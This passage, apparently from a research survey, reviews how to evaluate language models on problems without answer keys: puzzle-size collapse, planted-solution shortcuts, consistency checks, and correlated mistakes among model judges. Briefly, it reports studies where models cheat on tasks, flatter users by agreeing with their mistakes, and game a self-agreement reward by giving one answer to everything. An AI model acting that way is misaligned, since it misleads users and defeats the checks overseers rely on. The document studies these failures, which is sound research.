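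Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. On small puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles both scored close to zero. This happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing, a size that takes only 11 moves to solve. As the puzzles neared these sizes, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well within their length limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

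Skeptics welcomed the result. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that the AI pioneer Herb Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957, but conceded that many people also fail with eight disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment for the models' failures. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs some 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some models had said they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing had a worse problem, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models received zeros for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always succeeded, though in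 only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. The objection about output length was only partly right, because solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and argued that the models chose to stop early. In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with more than five pairs. They replied that the models typically made illegal moves within the first 50 moves of an eight-disk solution, long before reaching the output limit. They also rejected the program test, because a model can write a well-known program without being able to carry out its steps.

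Both sides had a point, but they were measuring different abilities. A model that writes the program has shown that it can specify the procedure, while listing the moves tests how reliably it can carry that procedure out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each answer short, the model still failed at around eight disks. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three.

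The larger puzzle, with 100 pairs and a boat for four, is easier. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, and the same two moves repeat until everyone is across, 197 moves in all. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has very few valid solutions, and the player has to search for one. Ranking the two puzzles by number of pairs would put them in the wrong order.

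### When the scale creates the collapse

Much of the Hanoi collapse may come from measuring difficulty in disks instead of moves. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple study, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its chance of making a correct move was constant and one mistake ruined the solution, that chance was about 99.3%. The same reliability would give success rates of 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The apparent breakdown between seven disks and nine would then come from having four times as many moves to get right, with no change in reliability per move.

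*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels scrambled so that they could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern that fitted an accumulation of small random errors. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' result is also compatible with this explanation, since errors still accumulate when the model gives its moves a few at a time.

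Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost perfect on the first step, but after 15 steps fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Its error rate also rose over the course of a run. When they planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes afterwards. Reasoning models did not show this effect, but for ordinary models it means that assuming a constant error rate is too simple.

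Random slips don't explain all of the Apple results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If slips were equally likely at every move, the first one should come at about the same point in both. Claude also failed by the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle, which should rarely happen to a model that gets 99% of its moves right. The difficulty there probably lay in the search or, as Shojaee and colleagues suspected, in the puzzle's unfamiliarity.

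Newer models can handle much longer tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' test, GPT-5 kept a correct running total for over 2,100 steps in a single answer, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) still found sudden failures when it tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, passing about 80% of all tests, but the model that reached the highest level varied by puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. On logic problems, GPT-5 Pro reached the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third onward. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking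 passed the easiest level of Sudoku, and no model passed a harder one. The strict answer format may partly explain the Sudoku results, since any formatting error counted as a failure. All six models now have stronger successors, so these failure levels are probably out of date.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real procedure should get worse gradually, while a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. It calculates the chance of solving the puzzle by raising the chance of a correct step to the power of the number of moves. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a model that follows the procedure will appear to collapse.

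The format of a test can matter as much as the size of the puzzle. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles when it had to answer in one go and 56.0% when it could check and correct its work.

A sudden drop in accuracy on a constructed difficulty scale is therefore weak evidence that an easy-to-hard method has stopped working. Researchers should first run a solver on every test problem, which would have exposed the impossible crossings. They should also plot accuracy against the number of steps and report the error rate per step. If that rate stays constant, the method has carried over to larger problems, even if almost every complete solution contains an error.

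### Traces left by planting

Building a problem around a known answer can make it easier than a natural problem of the same size. The clearest example is satisfiability, the task of assigning true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", which is met when at least one of its three parts holds.

To plant a solution, the maker picks the values first, then writes conditions at random and throws out any that those values violate. Each of a condition's three parts either matches the planted values or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns. The maker throws out only the pattern in which nothing matches, and any given part matches in four of the remaining seven, or 57% of the time. So if A is true in the planted solution, "A is true" will appear more often than "A is false".

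With simple planting, a solver can exploit a bias in the conditions by counting how often each variable appears in each form. If each variable appears in 100 conditions, the more common form gives the planted value more than nine times out of ten, without any reasoning about how the conditions fit together. Random conditions with no planted solution don't have this bias. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) describes this weakness. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) notes earlier proofs that planted solutions are easier to find when there are many conditions per variable.

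The bias matters for easy-to-hard tests because a model could learn to solve small problems by counting and then solve large ones the same way. Its accuracy would hold up well, so the method would appear to generalize, but counting would be useless on problems without a planted answer.

Some ways of planting hide the answer better. For graph coloring, where linked points must have different colors, the 2009 paper gives every point a random color and then links random pairs whose colors differ. The result shares many properties with problems that have no planted solution. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) identifies other problems where planted and random versions become equivalent as they grow, but warns that exhaustive search may solve them relatively easily.

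Hiding the answer can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the maker keeps only conditions in which an odd number of parts match the planted values. Each part then matches exactly half the time, so counting reveals nothing. But the requirement that an odd number of parts match is a simple equation, and a list of such equations can be solved by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) ranks this form of planting highest on its scale of concealment and notes the same weakness.

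Researchers can check for such shortcuts by testing a model on unplanted problems small enough for a solver to settle. If the model does much better on planted problems of the same size and density, it has probably learned to detect the planting.

### Predicting results on natural problems

Researchers could test directly whether constructed difficulty resembles real difficulty by running the same methods on both. They would train the same model separately with several easy-to-hard methods, then test each on constructed problems of increasing size and on natural problems whose expert labels they had withheld. If the constructed problems are a good stand-in, the methods should rank in roughly the same order on both. If a method's performance declines slowly on one, it should also decline slowly on the other.

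Using one model throughout is important because stronger models tend to do better on everything. Almost any two tests will therefore agree to some extent across models of different sizes, and that agreement is little help in choosing a training method.

No study here runs this whole test. Separate experiments suggest that results can differ greatly between problems with constructed difficulty and those with real difficulty. Training on short arithmetic problems greatly improved Mordig and colleagues' 3B model on much longer ones, while Sun and colleagues' generator barely improved on the hard levels of MATH. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

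Most of the correlations compare models, and they vary widely. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a correlation of 0.743 between accuracy on questions written by a model and accuracy on questions written by people. The correlation was 0.276 when the model's questions were so easy that almost all were answered correctly. *S3Eval* (2023) reports that scores on artificial and real data tables were closely related, but that looking up values in a list was a poor guide to reasoning. *HELMET* (2024), a study of models reading long texts, found that artificial tasks generally predicted performance on realistic tasks less well than document retrieval tests, though the more complex artificial tasks were better predictors than the simpler ones.

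*Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) trained models on artificial graph problems and found a correlation of −0.336 between performance on these problems and average performance on real-world tasks. Better performance on the constructed problems went with slightly worse performance on the real ones.

Even tests made of natural-looking questions can be poor predictors of performance on practical tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 models' scores on common-sense tests with their scores on eight practical tasks. To check that any link held across developers, they repeatedly left out one of six model families and tested whether the pattern in the other five predicted the left-out family's results. It did so consistently for only a few tasks. The same check would be a suitable way to test whether scores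 on constructed problems predict scores on real ones.

Other researchers train models on puzzles and test them on mathematics. *SynLogic* (2025) trained models on artificial logic problems and no mathematics. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 0.3% to 10.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.5% to 19.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model. But both were base models, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write out their reasoning at length.

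How much puzzle training helps on other problems depends a good deal on the puzzles. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) automatically rewrote 30 kinds of puzzle and compared training on the new versions with training on the originals, using the same number of problems and steps. The new versions led to a score 4.9 points higher on the 2025 AIME, or about one and a half more problems out of 30. Adding abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI collection to a mixture of mathematics and logic coincided with a drop of 3.9 to 5.0 points. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on Sudoku and a similar number puzzle sometimes made models worse at logic questions.

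*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, first with worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual solutions. The reinforcement learning raised its score on part of OMEGA from 48.5% to 54.5%. OMEGA's problems also come from generators, so this gain shows transfer from one constructed task to another.

These experiments are good evidence that training on puzzles can help with mathematics. But large puzzles are a useful stand-in for hard mathematics only if the method that works best on the puzzles also works best on the mathematics, and the experiments don't show whether it does.

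*What's my model inside of?* (2024) compares constructed tasks to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. Failure is a warning, but testing on real data is still necessary after a success. The comparison seems about right for easy-to-hard methods. If a method fails when only the length of the problem changes, and a copy of the model trained on long problems succeeds, there is little reason to trust the method on problems that are harder in several ways at once.

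Passing the constructed test is some evidence for a method, because many target problems involve long chains of steps, and a method that fails after twenty steps would be no use on them. But the test supplied a procedure that worked at every problem size, and on a research problem, finding the procedure may be most of the work.

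## Consistency checks that need no answer key

We can find some errors on target problems without an answer key, because a model's answers to related questions can contradict each other. A *consistency check* tests whether several answers can all be true together, and requires only a rule that links them.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr gave such rules a general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If some questions stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q:

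$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers, which nobody needs to know. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one is wrong.

One example from 2023 uses the 2026 football World Cup. A team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so Argentina's chance of winning can't be higher than its chance of advancing from its group. If a model puts the chance of winning at 50% and the chance of advancing at 40%, at least one estimate is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that programmers have long used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, when checking a single output is difficult or expensive.

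Many checks together give a minimum error rate. Suppose a model answers yes or no to 100 statements and to their 100 negations, and contradicts itself on 30 of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong. In each of the other 70 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the overall error rate could be as high as 85%. Disagreement between two models gives a similar minimum, but it can't reveal errors they share.

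### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four rules that any amateur can verify:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it should not change the evaluation.
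- If White and Black swap setups, and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- Playing the engine's recommended move should barely change the evaluation, which already assumes best play.

The rotated boards were random positions with four pieces on each side. The other positions came from master-level games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

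| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large discrepancies were rare but sometimes severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move was a blunder that let White go for checkmate.

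Eight times as much look-ahead reduced failures of the recommended-move check by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the discrepancy. Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest discrepancies. With 1,600 steps of look-ahead, it found discrepancies above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% for random sampling. The measured violation rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers look for violations.

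Equally strong engines can also differ in consistency. The researchers tuned two versions of Stockfish to match Leela's playing strength. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 5.1% of positions for the version with a neural network and 1.6% for the version with handwritten rules. The version with handwritten rules needed far more search to reach the same strength, which probably explains its better consistency.

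### Forecasts, court cases and later outcomes

The language models of 2023 did much worse. Fluri and colleagues asked them for the probability of an event and of its negation, which should add up to 100%. The total was off by more than 20 points in 53% of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% for GPT-4. They also tested Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-4 strongly violated it in 59% of cases, not much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69%.

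In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. The researchers also tested a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact it had weighted most heavily, half of its "no" verdicts became "yes".

Newer models handle the simplest rules better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested correctly handled events that exclude each other and events nested like the World Cup example. More demanding tests exposed problems in late 2024, when Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee. If a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election, a bettor can sell it a bet on each party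 for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks, with the threshold for failure equivalent to giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%.

Forecasts are especially useful for studying these checks because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues compared violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 or 0. Violations of a conditional probability check predicted the score best. This check requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. The correlation between these violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation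 check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

For all ten checks together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU's college questions, which have little to do with forecasting, had correlations nearly as high, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link may therefore reflect that stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues partly acknowledge. A second measure of violations had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a test over a longer period.

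*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief after reasoning. If reasoning predictably moves a 70% forecast to 80%, the model should have started at 80%. In forecasting, more predictable changes went with worse Brier scores, controlling for the choice of model. The researchers did not find this link when models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. Without labels, it would have been hard to tell that the check was informative in forecasting but possibly not in predicting paper acceptance.

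### Consistent and always wrong

A model that contradicts itself has made an error, but a model can pass every check and still be wrong. For example, a chess engine that rated every position 0, a draw, would pass all four chess checks every time, but it would be wrong about every position where one side has a forced win.

That engine would be easy to catch because its answers never vary. A model that dated every historical event ten years too late would be harder to spot, because it would put events in the right order, with the right intervals between them, and no two of its dates would conflict.

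Adding checks can expose some bad models. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. But even a model that passes a complete set of checks can still be badly wrong about the world. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes such a set, a test based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. A program searches for a combination of bets against the model's probabilities that makes money whatever happens. If none exists, the probabilities all fit a single distribution, and no other test of the same answers can find a violation of the rules of probability.

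Passing a check is good evidence that a model is reliable only if an unreliable model would probably have failed it. Suppose a model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If reliable models pass 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30%, a pass raises the chance that the model is reliable from 50% to 75%.

### Training on the check

Now suppose developers train models until both kinds pass 99% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance at 50%, so the check no longer provides evidence, even if training has made some of the models better.

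In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched its most common one. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. When it was trained on a difficult set of competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as its reward for agreeing with itself rose sharply. It had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

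The collapse came sooner on the difficult set than on an easier one, which is a bad sign for target problems. Stopping training at the peak avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that the peak came at about the same step on every labeled test they tried, so a different labeled test might be good enough for finding it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested other models and found that long training on majority votes worked only for those specialized in mathematics. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), theory predicts that training on such rewards strengthens whichever answer is most common at the start, so it helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

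Improvement on one check may not carry over to others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, but found that this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on checks they had not targeted. Training for accuracy may improve consistency more than enforcing consistency improves accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on the actual outcomes of events reduced the guaranteed profit from contradictions by 15%, although consistency on negations got worse.

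Consistency training can also strengthen a stable fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Cheating on tasks decreased in 63% of runs, but flattery, meaning agreement with users' mistakes, decreased in only 25% and usually got worse. They suggest this is because cheating takes many forms, while flattery varies little between prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, flattery hardly changed on average.

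Training for consistency may still be worthwhile. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for it, but warn that a model could avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, and recommend combining it with ordinary training. Developers who train models for consistency, or train probes to give consistent answers, should keep some kinds of check out of training to use as evidence later.

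### Comparing easy, hard and target problems

To validate an easy-to-hard method, researchers could run the same consistency checks on labeled easy problems, labeled hard problems and the target problems. For example, they could measure how often a model contradicts itself when it judges statements and their negations. The labeled problems would show how many errors go with a given rate of contradiction.

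| | Easy tier | Hard tier | Target problems: jump | Target problems: flat line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 2% | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 10% | at least 10% | at least 2% |

On both labeled tiers, the error rate is 2.5 times the rate of contradictory pairs. If that ratio held on the target problems, a jump in the contradiction rate to 20% would mean that half of the answers were wrong. But the ratio may not hold there, and the contradictions alone prove only that at least 10% of the answers are wrong, which is no higher than the error rate on the hard tier. The jump is still a strong warning, because it shows that the model is behaving differently on the target problems.

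The jump may have causes other than the method. The model may be unable to solve the target problems, or its answers may vary at random. Asking the identical question several times measures this randomness, which accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations in Fluri and colleagues' forecasting tests. Running the checks on a copy of the model without easy-to-hard training would show whether the jump existed before that training. The checks may also be faulty, since people are more likely to change a question's meaning by accident when they don't fully understand it.

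A flat contradiction rate rules out very little. If 4% of pairs are contradictory, the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. The model may have switched to vague answers or probabilities near 50%, which researchers can check by looking at the answers. It may also have learned the wrong rule. For example, a reward model that prefers tidy solutions will usually give the same verdict regardless of how the question is worded, so its contradictions may stay rare even as it makes more errors.

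Researchers who suspect that a model has learned a particular wrong rule, such as favoring tidy solutions, can design a check for it. They could rewrite a solution untidily without changing the mathematics and see whether its score drops. If it does, at least one of the two scores is wrong, and researchers can tell this without knowing whether the solution is correct. Such checks can only detect wrong rules that someone has thought to test for.

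## Agreement between models and the problem of shared mistakes

A model can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, so researchers also compare its answers with those of other models. If a second model, built and trained separately, gives the same answer to a hard problem, that answer seems more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

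### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When judges' errors are independent, the rates at which they agree reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose three judges mark the same statements true or false, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first two agree whenever both are right (72% of statements) or both are wrong (2%), so they agree on 74%. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Anyone can observe these three rates without knowing which statements are true. If a₁₂ is the agreement rate between judges 1 and 2, and so on, then

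$$\text{accuracy of judge 1} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

The three rates correctly give 0.9. But judges who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would have the same agreement rates. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) point out this symmetry in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* and resolve it by assuming that most judges do better than chance.

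Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, for grading doctors' decisions without knowing the right ones. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each doctor's error rate from it. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Platanios and colleagues added logical rules, such as that nothing can be both a city and an animal. On four real datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies.

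Shared mistakes make such estimates too high. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of statements. All three are wrong on the same 10%, and each makes independent mistakes on another 10%. The formula gives an accuracy of about 90% because it treats the shared mistakes as correct answers.

Hard problems make shared mistakes more likely. If two models each get 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones wrong, and the test contains equal numbers of both, each is wrong on 25% of questions overall. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on about 6% of questions. But even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 10%, because both make most of their errors on the same half of the test. Models may also learn the same misconceptions, since they train on much of the same text. Mistakes on easy questions are more often random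 slips, which rarely coincide.

### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as two judges accepting the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

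The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. The table shows what happens when one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%.

| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | Better judge's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about half |
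| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | none |

The judges are equally accurate in all three rows, yet false agreement varies tenfold. Researchers therefore need to know the correlation as well as each judge's accuracy to tell how far to trust the judges when they agree, and measuring the correlation requires labels.

### Shared mistakes that need no labels to prove

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels, that two models share some mistakes. They extended consistency checks from one model to two, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if no one knows which claim is false.

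Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. Those 6 shared errors are provable, so false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. Without an answer key, these cases look the same as agreement on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better minimum is possible without further assumptions. Swapping which claim in a pair is true would leave the models' verdicts the same but turn agreement on a true claim into agreement on a false one. The maximum is much less useful, since every claim that both models accept could be false.

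The study tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, logical inference, reading comprehension and film reviews. In total, there were 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. The study took each model's verdict from the probability it assigned to "yes" and, separately, from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

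When the two methods were set to accept equal shares of claims, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by one kind of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The label-free minimum accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. But many of the models tended to say yes to everything, which makes contradictions common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. The minimum would be close to zero for models trained to avoid contradictions, however many mistakes they shared. It is also guaranteed only if each pair contains one true claim and one false claim.

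In the same experiment, Gorbett and colleagues also used error rates estimated by Dawid and Skene's method to set an upper limit on false agreement. Because the models shared errors, the actual rate on the film reviews exceeded this limit for about two thirds of the model pairs.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models without a relative in the test were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with the second probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs, while with the first probe it was still about one percentage point lower for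 mixed pairs. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than choosing models by who made them.

### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

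Some of the overlap is hard to explain. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as their agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. This adjustment is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the trend.

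Wrong answer keys may explain part of this agreement. Suppose 3% of a test's keys are wrong and two models each give the truly correct answer 95% of the time, with independent errors. On about 90% of the questions where both models are marked wrong, both would actually be right, so they would appear to make the same mistake. Better models match a wrong key less often, so this effect grows as models improve. Both studies are worth repeating on a test with carefully checked answers.

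Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers, because errors they shared with it were marked correct. It also underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions that model had got wrong. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models judged free-form answers. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%).

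Similarity between models also matters for training. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The strong model gained more from the weak model's labels on tasks where their mistakes differed more. The link weakened but remained after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A standard formula converts k judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

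$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's overall shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. Some verdicts counted as errors may be defensible, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were sometimes closely divided.

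*SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product data for online shops and found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This panel still outperformed every individual judge, whereas on Kohli's questions the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel.

### When consensus shows that an answer is right

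Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) states this as an exact condition. Suppose a model answers a question many times, and no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of its wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can make up more than 1/L of all its answers, so any answer with a larger share must be correct. If L is 4, for example, an answer that appears 30% of the time is correct, even though it is not the majority.

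If every mistake comes from the same misreading, L is 1 and the threshold is 100%. No answer can exceed that, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. Yes-or-no questions always have this problem because they have only one wrong answer. So if each model on a panel reports only that a new AI system is "safe" or "unsafe", their consensus cannot certify the verdict, however large the panel is. Mathematics problems with numerical answers have more possible wrong answers, so mistakes can be more spread out.

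Estimating L requires known answers, so Khanbayov and Kurban had a program generate charts along with questions about them. It drew each dataset in eight styles, changing details such as the colors, fonts and plotting software. The correct answer stayed the same across styles, so if a model's answer changed, at least one of its answers was wrong. They tested three models that can read images, all from 2024 or early 2025.

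Taking the most common answer across the eight drawings raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points over using a single drawing. Asking eight times about one drawing barely helped. Khanbayov and Kurban also paired charts whose most common answer was right with charts whose most common answer was wrong. The chart with the right answer had higher agreement in about 86% to 91% of pairs, counting ties as half.

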